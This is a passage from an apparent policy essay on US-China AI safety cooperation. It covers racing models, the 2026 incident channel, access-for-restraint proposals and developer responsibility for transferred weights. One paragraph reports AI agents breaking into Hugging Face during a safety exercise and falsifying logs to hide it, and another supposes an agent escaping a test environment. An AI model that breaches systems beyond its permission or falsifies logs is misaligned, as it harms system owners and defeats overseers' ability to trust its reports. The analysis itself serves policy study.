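If the two states are equally capable and know it, then with these payoffs each chooses a safety level of 2/(*mη*), or complete safety if that number is above 1. Safety therefore falls as enmity rises and as small leads become more decisive. When *mη* is about 2.2, each state chooses a safety level of 0.9 and accepts a 10% risk of disaster.

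In the model, both states might gain know-how that raises their safety by 0.04 without slowing them down. If they went on as before, the risk would drop to 6%. But each had settled on 10% because beyond that point a little more speed was not worth the extra danger, and the know-how does not change that tradeoff. Each therefore cuts its own safety effort by 0.04, and the risk returns to exactly 10%. If one state already had the know-how and gave it to the other, the gift would have the same effect as extra research capability, because the recipient could move faster while staying as safe as before.

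The result changes if the know-how makes every unit of safety effort about 4% more effective instead of adding a fixed amount. Neither state in this model then has a reason to cut its effort, and the risk falls to 6% and stays there. A better testing method is closer to this case, while a filter that a developer can install once and leave alone is closer to the fixed amount. The distinction is rarely this clear in practice, but it gives some reason to prefer sharing test methods.

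Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a related model by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe, finds that competition can completely erode the benefit of a safety breakthrough. But it adds that if developers already push performance about as far as they can, they cannot respond to better safety by going much faster, so the risk has to fall. Safety research may therefore help most when developers care least about safety. A breakthrough can even raise the total risk, but in that model only under restrictive assumptions that the group considers highly unlikely to hold in practice.

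Stafford and colleagues take that possibility more seriously. In their model, a small improvement in safety can lead a state to deploy a version of the technology that it would otherwise have thought too dangerous, which raises the total risk. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the risk. States that are bitter enemies reach this level sooner because they are already willing to use dangerous versions. This result is mildly encouraging for the United States and China, although in the model their enmity also makes a disaster more likely to begin with.

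*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates this effect with a more recent model, in which AI laboratories divide their computing power between research and other uses. When each unit of safety effort achieves more, the laboratories race faster, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. In one case they raise the share of computing power that goes to research from 50% to 61%, and the risk of disaster falls only to 66%. When the model instead fixes safety work at a quarter of all computing power, the laboratories put the rest into research and would use more if they had it, yet the risk falls further, to 53.6%. The absolute risks are this high because of the model's assumptions, so the proportions are more informative.

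An experiment with people also provides some evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. They responded to the opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Governments may behave differently from volunteers in a game, where nobody can cause a real disaster. But the result agrees with Stafford and colleagues, who find that the most dangerous competitor is one that is behind but still close enough to win by cutting corners. If China is in that position, it would be strongly tempted to use any safety know-how it is given to develop AI faster.

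### A worked case

Suppose that a Chinese laboratory has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident over the next few years, and that American know-how would cut the chance to 6%. If the laboratory then feels safer, shortens its tests and releases models sooner, and this raises the chance to 9%, the risk will have fallen by only one percentage point instead of the four the United States hoped for.

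That assumes the laboratory gives back three-quarters of the gain. If it gave back only the 26–34% in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the risk would settle at about 7.0–7.4%.

Sharing also has a downside for the United States, because the rival's laboratory now works faster and is more likely to be first to reach some important capability. Sharing is worthwhile if the drop in accident risk, multiplied by the harm an accident would do to the United States, is greater than the rise in the rival's chance of winning, multiplied by the harm of losing. The table gives the largest rise in the rival's chance of winning that the United States should accept.

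| Cost of an accident to the United States | If the risk stays at 6% | If the risk returns to 9% |
|---|---|---|
| The same as losing the race | 4 points | 1 point |
| Five times as much | 20 points | 5 points |
| Twenty times as much | 80 points | 20 points |

People who agree about how the laboratory would behave may still disagree about cooperation with China because they disagree about which outcome is worse. Someone who fears an accident that could kill millions of people in both countries should share a great deal, even knowing that the laboratory will waste most of the benefit, while someone who thinks losing to China would be about as bad as the accident should share almost nothing that speeds the laboratory up.

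How much a country gains from sharing safety know-how also depends on the kind of accident being prevented. If a faulty model shuts down a hospital in Chengdu, the harm is terrible but mostly stays in China, so narrow self-interest gives Washington little reason to prevent it. An AI agent that spreads between networks could reach American hospitals within hours. A country therefore gains more from sharing know-how about controlling agents than know-how about, say, medical advice.

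The calculation leaves out how American laboratories would respond. If they saw a Chinese competitor speeding up, they might cut their own safety work, and sharing would then have raised the risk in the United States while lowering it in China. The calculation also assumes that China could not soon develop the method itself. If it could, the United States would gain less and lose less by sharing.

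### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Little more followed until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun then confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower purpose, "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models".

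That purpose is awkward for China, which is courting other countries with open-source AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Anyone can download a model with public weights, including the criminals and terrorists Bessent has in mind. The two governments could agree to guard closed models more carefully, but a promise to keep all advanced models away from such people would require China to give up part of its strategy.

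The two sides discussed AI again on the weekend of 19–20 September, before Xi's state visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which carries state news agency Xinhua's account, describes "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during consultations on economic and trade issues. Bessent called the talks "very successful". The United States proposed that the countries notify each other of certain AI incidents that affect national security, according to The Indian Express's *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

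The governments announced the result in separate statements on 25 and 26 September, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
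| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The differences in wording are small. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the two channels presumably cover the same incidents, but neither statement defines "incident".

China also described the dialogue in broader terms than the United States did. On 28 September Guo called it an "important pathway" for making AI benefit everyone and said it should rest on respect, fairness and reciprocity. He also said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. Bessent spoke of protocols for specific threats, such as uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons skills to non-state groups. China's position is compatible with an incident channel, but "reciprocity"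 might also mean that China expects something in return for its reports. Easing the chip controls is an obvious candidate, although Guo did not mention them.

The two governments seem to worry about some of the same things. A Chinese standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, covers models that improve themselves, deceive their testers or break out of test environments. Poe Zhao, an analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, points out that the framework is only guidance and does not give independent evaluators a right to enter a laboratory during training. China's binding rules let regulators inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI to the public, so American know-how given to a Chinese company could easily reach the Chinese state, whatever the company promised.

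The next round was due in November, around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The American broadcaster VOA asked several experts what to expect, and none predicted a major agreement. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic aim was for each side to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Brookings scheduled an online event for 23 November, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), on how the governments were moving forward with the dialogue and the channel.

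### Telling a rival about an accident

An incident channel does not have to transfer any safety know-how. If an agent built on an American model escaped from a test and got into a Chinese port's computers, American officials could use the channel to tell China that the agent was American, that nobody had sent it, which addresses it was using and whether the developer had stopped it. Chinese engineers could then block it, and Chinese generals would have less reason to take it for an attack.

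None of this would teach China how to build a safer test environment. To do that, the developer would have to explain why its monitoring missed the escape and how it had since improved the monitoring. In the statements of 25 and 26 September, the governments committed to exchanging views and setting up a channel, but the passages on AI contain no promise to share methods. Trump has made clear that he does not want to share America's technological lead with China, so agreeing to share methods would require a considerable change of policy.

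The port is imaginary, but AI agents have broken into real systems. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel.

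Triolo says that before the channel can work, each government must require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents, since officials cannot pass on what they do not know. The two countries then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. If they set the threshold too low, important warnings could get lost among trivial ones. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons.

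Sisson also separates accidents from deliberate attacks, but a government that had used an AI agent to attack its rival could use the channel to call the attack an accident. The recipient would have to judge whether to believe it from the agent's behaviour and the sender's record of honesty. A habit of reporting small, embarrassing accidents would make a later denial more believable, which is a good reason to start using the channel before a crisis.

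Even a bare notification that an agent had defeated strong defences would reveal to the rival how capable the agent is. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, such information can reduce or increase the danger. States compete less if they learn that one is far ahead, but each may cut safety drastically to win if they learn that they are close. Openness is safer overall in the model except when a small lead is nearly enough to decide the race. McGuire thinks that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so the two countries may be near the dangerous case. This is a reason to keep details of capability out of reports, but only a weak reason not to report a runaway agent, because the country the agent has entered can often see for itself what the agent can do.

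The PAL precedent is more relevant to what might come later. America gave the Soviet Union simple designs that helped to prevent a disaster both sides feared. For AI, the closest equivalent may be a method for cutting off a runaway agent. It would add little to what a model can do, although a hostile state could study it for ways to keep its own agents running. Such a method would be easier to discuss if officials and engineers from the two countries already knew one another through the incident channel.

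### What competing developers tell one another

Developers face a smaller version of the same problem. Each gains if its competitors avoid an accident that would turn the public or the government against all of them, but none wants to help a competitor build a better product.

Frontier developers are most willing to share the information that is least damaging to disclose. Many have published safety frameworks, which set out how they identify dangers and what they will do when a model becomes too risky. Bucknall and colleagues count 13 developers that agreed to publish theirs by the Paris summit of February 2025, in addition to those that already had. A research institute under China's industry ministry organised a similar set of voluntary commitments, and 17 companies signed the first version. Developers can use these documents to compare their policies with a competitor's, but a policy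 of testing for biological dangers does not explain how to run the test.

Sharing findings about particular models takes more trust. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. This had little commercial cost because neither company had to reveal how it trained its models. Anthropic's plan to share its approach to nuclear questions with competitors also has little commercial cost, since few customers choose a chatbot based on how it filters those questions.

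The June order on Fable 5 may make developers more cautious. Amazon's chief executive may have been right to tell US officials about the jailbreak, but developers now know they can lose a product because of a flaw another company finds. That gives them a reason to keep outsiders away from their models and their lists of known weaknesses. A rule that gave developers a short, fixed time to repair a flaw before anyone else heard of it would ease this fear. Security researchers already do this with ordinary software, though they make exceptions when attackers are using the flaw.

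## Proposals to trade access for restraint

In the deals so far, governments got AI in exchange for money, land, electricity and permission to sell. Several writers suggest asking for restraint instead. A state would get powerful AI, or some of the wealth it creates, if it agreed either not to build dangerous systems or to build them only under common rules. They borrow the idea from nuclear diplomacy, which has relied on a similar bargain for more than half a century.

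### Reactors in exchange for inspections

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a programme to spread the civilian uses of nuclear energy. The speech led to the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. The agency promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made the exchange explicit. Members without nuclear weapons renounce them and let the IAEA check that their nuclear material stays in civilian use. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology and commits members to sharing it. The five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Inspectors measure the fuel going into and out of a reactor, seal containers and install cameras, so that missing plutonium shows up in the accounts. A member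 can leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

India never joined, and its first nuclear test shows what can go wrong when a supplier relies on a promise. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but the suppliers did not obtain a right to inspect. India then built its own plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel. It used that plutonium in a device that it exploded under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974.

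India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The label had some basis, because both superpowers had studied using nuclear explosions to dig canals and release natural gas. Canada had given India technology that India could use without further help, in return for a promise that India could interpret for itself.

Canada cut off nuclear cooperation, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their export rules. But nobody could take back the plutonium or what Indian engineers had learned, and the reactor ran until 2010. The penalty did not last either, because in 2008 the group, at American urging, exempted India from its ban on nuclear sales to countries that refuse full inspections.

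### Four offers

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) follows the nuclear model most closely. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep high-risk systems away from non-members. They could enforce this because the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the AI chip supply chain. States that stand to gain least from AI would help decide what they receive, which could include subsidised use of frontier models, reserved computing capacity, training or cash.

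An intergovernmental body would write the safety standards, and each member would adopt them into its own law. To check compliance, the body's experts could carry out inspections and members could assess one another, as states already do under international rules against money laundering. Powerful members would also use their intelligence services. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of access to frontier chips and models.

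Under this scheme a country could earn access through its conduct. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had instead sorted countries into three groups by their relations with Washington (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Later proposals would make the penalty harsher. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes barring states from importing advanced chips unless an international body has certified their regulation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a scheme in which certified states would also have to restrict their trade in AI products with uncertified states.

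In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposes offering AI's benefits in exchange for political support. Under his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, building quickly and keeping chips from adversaries. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior, and would offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Eventually its adversaries would be so isolated that they would do better to stop competing and take the same deal. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, although membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not depend on a country's form of government. He does not name an inspector or ask recipients to have their models tested.

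*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes how a leading state or its companies could share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or the money that AI earns. They could make any of these conditional on joining a safety agreement. The report also recommends considering monitoring and evaluation, so that suppliers can verify that recipients develop AI safely.

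The fourth proposal concerns China. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. Their 2026 paper, *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, therefore calls for the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries. Throttling presumably means cutting off the chips, computing power and models that Chinese laboratories depend on. If so, China would mostly be accepting restraint to keep access it already has.

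| Proposal | Offer | Condition | Check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | Model access, computing capacity, training or cash | Regulate frontier AI at home and keep it from non-members | Inspections, peer review, national intelligence | Expulsion, and loss of chips and models |
| Amodei | A share in the benefits of powerful AI | Support the coalition; adversaries stop competing with it | None named | Isolation, and a militarily superior opponent |
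| Dennis and colleagues | Resources, access or money | Join an agreement on AI safety | Monitoring and evaluation | Loss of the benefits |
| Goldstein and Salib | No throttling, and no permanent second place | Slow down together | Would have to cover both countries' laboratories | Throttling |

### Would a state rather build its own model?

Most countries could not build a frontier model, so almost any access they are offered would be better than what they could build themselves. They may also be unable to afford access otherwise. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. Dennis and colleagues calculate that a year's subscription cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in a low-income country.

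But a promise not to build a frontier model means little from a state that could not build one anyway. Such a state could instead offer to turn away developers fleeing regulation elsewhere, or to stop companies on its territory from passing chips on. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* reports that the American chip rule of November 2026 covers Malaysia because Washington saw a higher than normal risk of diversion there. Malaysia's cooperation against smuggling might be more useful to the United States than a promise not to train a rival to GPT-6.

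Countries that could build useful models, but not the best ones, are harder to persuade. The American think tank CNAS (2025) recommends giving them access to valuable AI applications so that fewer of them want their own frontier computing power. This would suit a government that mainly wants better hospitals, but not one that wants a model nobody can switch off. Many governments wanted such a model more after the June order on Fable 5.

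China's restraint would matter most, but China has the least reason to accept an offer of access. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, yet China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. One reason is that Chinese laboratories can follow, by training on the answers of American models, copying methods that others have proved, and using smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow.

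On that estimate, China gains about seven months by following American developers. The United States cannot take all of this away, because some of it comes from published research and ideas that spread by word of mouth. China also already gets the benefit without promising anything. The threat of throttling is therefore worth less than seven months to the United States as a bargaining tool, though in a close race even four or five months might matter.

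The Chinese government seems to value independence more than access. It has avoided buying Nvidia's H200 chips to help its own chip industry grow, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. It has also told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that allow American surveillance, according to MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026). Chinese researchers like American models and reach them through overseas proxies, so the offer of access may appeal more to researchers than to the officials who would have to sign the deal.

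China can also answer a threat with one of its own. It controls roughly 70% of the global supply of rare earth minerals, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, and it restricted their export during the last trade war. American data centres rely on many Chinese components. Throttling would therefore hurt both countries, so China would have some reason to doubt that the United States would go through with it.

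Washington has meanwhile been selling the same access for money. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman 2026) recounts that in August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling certain advanced AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and that by December it had approved sales of the more capable H200. Once a buyer has the chips, the seller cannot also ask for restraint in return for them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) presents the United States as choosing between making deals over technology controls and enforcing them strictly. A trade of throttling for pacing would need both, because the controls have to be strict enough for China to want relief and the president has to be willing to grant it for something other than cash.

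### Could anyone see a breach?

Nuclear inspectors look for material that has few innocent uses, but the chips that train a dangerous model can also run a hospital's booking system, so counting chips does not show how they are used. O'Keefe proposes that governments monitor the companies that use the most computing power, which would reveal who might be training a frontier model. He accepts that nobody yet knows whether this can work at an acceptable cost. Chips that report on their own use might help, but no one has shown that they would withstand tampering by a capable state.

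His scheme works best if private companies do most of the development and governments police them in good faith. Governments would find it harder to police their own military laboratories, and they may also be lenient towards a national champion.

A limit on pace is harder to check than a safety standard. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" means or how to implement it. ChinaTalk considers two versions. In the first, governments could restrict laboratories' inputs, such as their computing power or their use of AI to automate research. In the second, laboratories could keep building but wait longer before releasing each new model.

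A delay before release is fairly easy to verify because releases are public, but it does not slow the growth of capabilities inside the laboratory. A limit on automated research would slow that growth but is harder to verify. An inspector would need to know what a company's AI agents were doing all day, which is close to the company's most valuable secret.

The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argues that a deal between the United States and China needs mutual self-interest but not mutual trust. Two rivals who both fear an accident may each prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but each would like it even better if the other slowed down alone. Self-interest can therefore hold such a deal together only if each side would probably catch the other cheating. That is why Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want faster work on technology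 for verifying agreements between parties that distrust each other, even though they are unsure that pacing AI development is worth its drawbacks.

India's test also suggests writing the condition narrowly. A promise to develop AI "responsibly" would leave as much room for interpretation as a promise to use a reactor for "peaceful purposes". An agreed limit on the computing power used to train any model would leave less room, but developers would find ways to get more capability within the limit, so officials would have to keep revising it.

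*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a study of earlier security agreements, finds that many international bodies have no direct power of enforcement. The states that make the chips would therefore have to expel any offender from the chip trade themselves, and they may hesitate if the offender is a good customer or a military ally.

### The commitment problem in two years

Even if a state can see whether the other side is complying, the other side could still back out later. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could break its promise to share, leaving recipients more vulnerable than if they had never relied on it. O'Keefe has the opposite worry, that a recipient could leave the agreement and keep the chips and weights, and the same deal could carry both risks.

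A hypothetical country has its own AI programme, worth 6 points a year to it after costs. A supplier offers it a better model, worth 8 points a year, if it closes the programme. Over two years the country would get 16 points from accepting the deal and 12 from keeping its own programme.

If the supplier offers hosted access, the country closes its programme in the first year and its engineers find other jobs. If the supplier cuts off access in the second year, the country cannot rebuild in time and gets nothing that year, so its total is 8. If *q* is the chance of a cut-off, the country can expect 8 + 8(1 − *q*) points, which is more than 12 only if *q* is below one half.

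The supplier might only need to threaten to cut the country off. In the second year, it could demand trade concessions or diplomatic support in exchange for continued access. The country would give up as much as 8 points to keep the model. Giving up more than 4 would leave it worse off than if it had refused the original deal, and a cautious government would foresee this.

If the supplier hands over the weights instead, the country doesn't have to fear a cut-off. At the end of the first year, it can keep its promise and receive the next model, again worth 8 points, or it can keep the old copy, by then worth 5, and use it to restart its programme, which adds another 4. Breaking the promise is worth 9 points, so the country breaks it. The supplier has gained one year of restraint and helped to create a better competitor.

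| What the country gets | Year one | Year two, if the deal holds | Year two, if it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 6 | 6 | Does not apply |
| Hosted access | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Weights | 8 | 8 | 9 |

Hosted access gives the country a strong reason to keep its promise, because the supplier can cut it off, but this also makes the country vulnerable to the supplier. Transferring the weights removes that vulnerability, but the supplier can then withhold only the next model if the country breaks its promise.

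If AI improves quickly, the offer of the next model may be enough to deter the country from restarting its programme. If the old copy were worth only 2 points by the second year, restarting would bring the country's total to 6, and it would do better to keep its promise and take the new version. Fast progress therefore makes a transfer of weights more like a subscription. This protects the supplier's commercial position better than it protects public safety, because a model that could help someone make a pathogen last year can still do so this year.

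Suppliers could make hosted access more attractive by leaving a deposit with a third party. If the country received a deposit worth 4 points to it whenever the supplier cut off access without good cause, it would end up with at least the 12 points it would get by refusing. But somebody would have to judge whether the cause was good, and the supplier would always claim that the country had cheated, so the deposit works only if there are inspections that both sides accept. The deposit would also have to cover threats to cut off access, which are easier to deny than an actual cut-off.

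The country could also keep a small programme on standby. Suppose this lowers its payoff by 1 point a year but would give it 4 points if it lost access. Its expected payoff would then be 14 − 3*q* points, which beats refusing as long as the chance of a cut-off is below two-thirds. The most the supplier could extract by threats would fall from 8 points to 3. This deal is better for the supplier than a stricter one that a nervous government won't sign, though the supplier might object that it offered access in return for closing the programme, not shrinking it.

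Other benefits are harder to withdraw than access but easier to withdraw than weights. Chips keep working after a recipient is expelled, but they age and need replacing. Yearly cash payments are easy to stop, and the recipient keeps no model when they end, though it may have spent some of the money on chips.

Dennis and colleagues discuss the "Windfall Clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. OpenAI had begun with a similar arrangement, which capped investors' returns and gave the rest to a non-profit organisation. By the time of their report, the company was reportedly planning to drop the arrangement to attract investors. A poor country that had given up its AI programme in return for a share of those profits would have had good reason to feel cheated.

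### Would sharing spread the danger?

The obvious objection to these proposals is that a recipient may misuse what it gets, as India did when it used nuclear assistance meant for peaceful purposes to build a bomb. Criminals may also gain access through a recipient with weak security. Dennis and colleagues add that sharing could draw a lagging country into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

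Supporters can reply that leading states do not have to share the most dangerous systems. They could instead pay for internet connections, or for applications in medicine, farming and education. Software that reads chest X-rays, for example, cannot produce a cyberattack on a power grid. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with such low-risk help, which seems hard to object to. But the safest offers also secure the least restraint, so the reply weakens as the stakes rise. A government able to build a frontier model will not give it up in return for software that reads X-rays.

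Refusing to share also has risks, because other suppliers exist. O'Keefe expects his scheme to have to compete with Chinese technological aid that comes with fewer conditions. A state that found the American terms too strict could download a Chinese model instead. This may be getting harder, because MacCarthy reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users. If it does, governments that want the best AI will have to bargain with Washington or Beijing, and both will be able to ask for more in return.

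### Would it entrench the leader?

The other main objection is that a country that gives up its own programme may never be able to restart it. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, stress that AI is developing within existing structural inequalities. Dennis and colleagues fear that leading states could use AI to extract concessions, as oil producers have done with oil. A deal's conditions could deepen this dependence. A ban on developing competing models, or a duty to use the supplier's cloud, would protect the supplier's market as well as the public, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which aim came first.

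O'Keefe answers by giving recipients a large say in what they are offered, and by suggesting procedures to restrain the more powerful members. He could also point out that most countries already rent their AI from American companies and have no say. For them, an agreement with written rights would be an improvement even if the United States stayed ahead. This argument is convincing for a country like Kenya but weak for China, which has something to lose.

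Amodei cannot give the same answer, because he hopes the democracies' superiority in AI might become a "durable advantage". Current Affairs, an American left-wing magazine, calls his view of international relations "shockingly simplistic" for pitting good democracies against bad autocracies. He would reply that AI controlled by an authoritarian government could be so terrible that democracies must be able to set the terms. Someone who accepts this might want the coalition to win but still doubt that its adversaries would agree to lose. An adversary that expects to end up permanently weaker has a reason to race or to sabotage the leader while it still can. Goldstein and Salib more realistically start from the assumption that China will reject permanent second place.

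The objection is strongest when the leader accepts no limits itself. Many countries without nuclear weapons complain that they met their obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty while the nuclear powers kept their arsenals. O'Keefe's scheme and a mutual deal on pace would both bind American laboratories as well as other countries'. Amodei's coalition would instead begin by developing AI faster.

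Amodei has since argued for slowing down. In his September 2026 essay, he says democracies can slow only as much as their lead over China allows, and should therefore make that lead as large as possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that "get ahead first" could become a permanent excuse for not regulating the speed of AI development. It would also undermine any offer to other states, because they would be accepting limits now in return for American restraint at an unspecified date.

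The United States might be able to accept limits before other countries do. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese laboratories learn so much from American releases that holding American models back for an extra six months might deprive them of roughly six months of new models to learn from. The gap between the two countries might then hardly change. The estimate is uncertain. A delay is only a weak limit, but it would give a foreign government some evidence that the United States accepts limits too, before that government has to decide whether to close its own programme.

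## Who answers for harm after a transfer

Suppose an intelligence agency asks a developer for a copy of a frontier model with its refusals trained out, so that analysts can study cyberattacks, and the developer delivers it. A year later, a technician at the agency's IT contractor sells the weights to a criminal gang. The gang uses the model to write malware that shuts down a chain of hospitals, and patients die.

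Asking who is responsible for these deaths may mean asking who caused them. The gang did, and so did the technician, the agency that kept the copy and the developer that made it. Blame is narrower, because it also depends on what people knew, intended and could have done instead. The hospitals' lawyers will ask who must pay, and if they cannot find the gang, they may sue a company that did little wrong. Somebody also has to prevent a repeat, and that job may fall to people who had no part in the attack, such as another developer about to deliver a similar copy.

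The party that pays for harm is often not the one that deserves blame. If the agency promised to cover the developer's losses, that promise determines who pays, but the developer may still deserve blame. A court may also award the hospitals nothing even though several parties behaved badly.

### Does a sale to a government shift the blame?

A developer could argue that its responsibility ended when it sold the model to a legitimate government. Officials have lawful authority to decide how to defend the country, and they knew what they were buying. Once they had the weights, only they could decide what the model did next. On this argument, the government is responsible for what followed because people answer for their own decisions.

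Much of this is right. If the model worked as described and the agency lied about its plans, most people would blame the agency. It is also far from clear that suppliers should approve each operation, an idea the Pentagon objected to in its dispute with Anthropic.

Officials hold their authority mainly on behalf of citizens who can vote them out, and patients in a foreign hospital never gave them that authority. The law also limits what officials can authorize, so a contract that permits "any lawful use" gives the buyer no authority for an unlawful one.

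A buyer's lawful authority does not excuse a seller who can foresee misuse. For example, a security ministry that used its last surveillance system to find and jail journalists might now want a model that can read millions of messages. The ministry acts within its country's laws, understands the model and would control its own copy, so all three premises are true. The developer would still share the blame for the next arrests because it had good reason to expect them. The argument therefore needs a fourth premise, that the seller had no good reason to expect misuse.

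Theft is foreseeable in a weaker sense. The developer could not have known which technician would be bribed, but anyone who works on securing weights knows that thieves bribe insiders. A careful developer would ask before delivery how the agency guards the files and who can copy them. A developer that did not ask is partly to blame for the theft.

What an agency knows about the model it buys depends largely on the developer, which watched the model through training and thousands of tests, while the agency received a finished file. If the developer noticed that the model invents details when it translates a certain dialect and kept quiet, it cannot say that the agency accepted that risk. Responsibility is harder to assign for a fault that nobody has found, but the developer should at least tell the agency what it has not tested. The developer will keep learning about the model from other customers,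 so its duty to warn continues after it has lost control of the agency's copy.

A developer that hands over a copy of its model weights is not to blame for failing to stop a later attack that uses them, because by then it could no longer control the copy. But it must still answer for the decision to hand the copy over, just as someone who lends a car to a drunk friend must answer for lending it, even though they have no control over the car when it crashes.

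In this case the developer also made the copy more dangerous to win the deal. Removing the refusals may have saved a skilled gang only some retraining, but it would have helped an amateur much more. The better criticism is that the developer may have removed too many refusals. Analysts who study network attacks do not need a model that explains how to grow a pathogen, and the developer could have kept the refusals on that subject.

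When a developer sells to a government, both are usually responsible for harm that follows. The agency's carelessness does not reduce the developer's blame, because it does not change how careful the developer was. But the developer can pass on most of the blame for later misuse, provided it sells to a buyer with a decent record, discloses what it knows, checks the buyer's security and removes only the safeguards that get in the way of the agency's work.

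### "Someone else would have supplied it"

The developer might add that refusing would have achieved nothing, because a competitor would have made the sale. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological warfare, can get a job in a laboratory that researches it. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with more zeal. Williams complained that utilitarians, who judge acts by their results, find it obvious that George should accept and overlook that he would be the one doing the work.

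In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin assess complicity by how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly the accomplice helped, how much the help contributed and how far the accomplice shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Help can count even if it turns out not to have been essential, as long as it could have been. On this view, a developer that knowingly equips the ministry is complicit in the arrests even if a competitor would have done the same, though the competitor's readiness can make the developer's contribution less central.

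They also hold that complicity can be the right choice overall. One of their cases is the refugee camps that formed outside Rwanda after the 1994 genocide, where aid agencies fed hungry families knowing that organisers of the killing controlled much of the food. Some agencies left, while others stayed and kept people alive. An agency that left was no longer supplying the killers with food, though its departure did not stop food from reaching them.

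Suppliers who say "someone else would have supplied it" often overstate how much of the harm would have happened anyway. Suppose that after a refusal the ministry has an 80% chance of finding another supplier, whose model would do half as much harm. The expected harm after a refusal is then 40% of the harm after a sale, so refusing prevents 60% of it. The excuse holds only if a substitute is nearly certain and nearly as good. OpenAI was ready to replace Anthropic at the Pentagon within hours, but the government still wanted Anthropic's Mythos.

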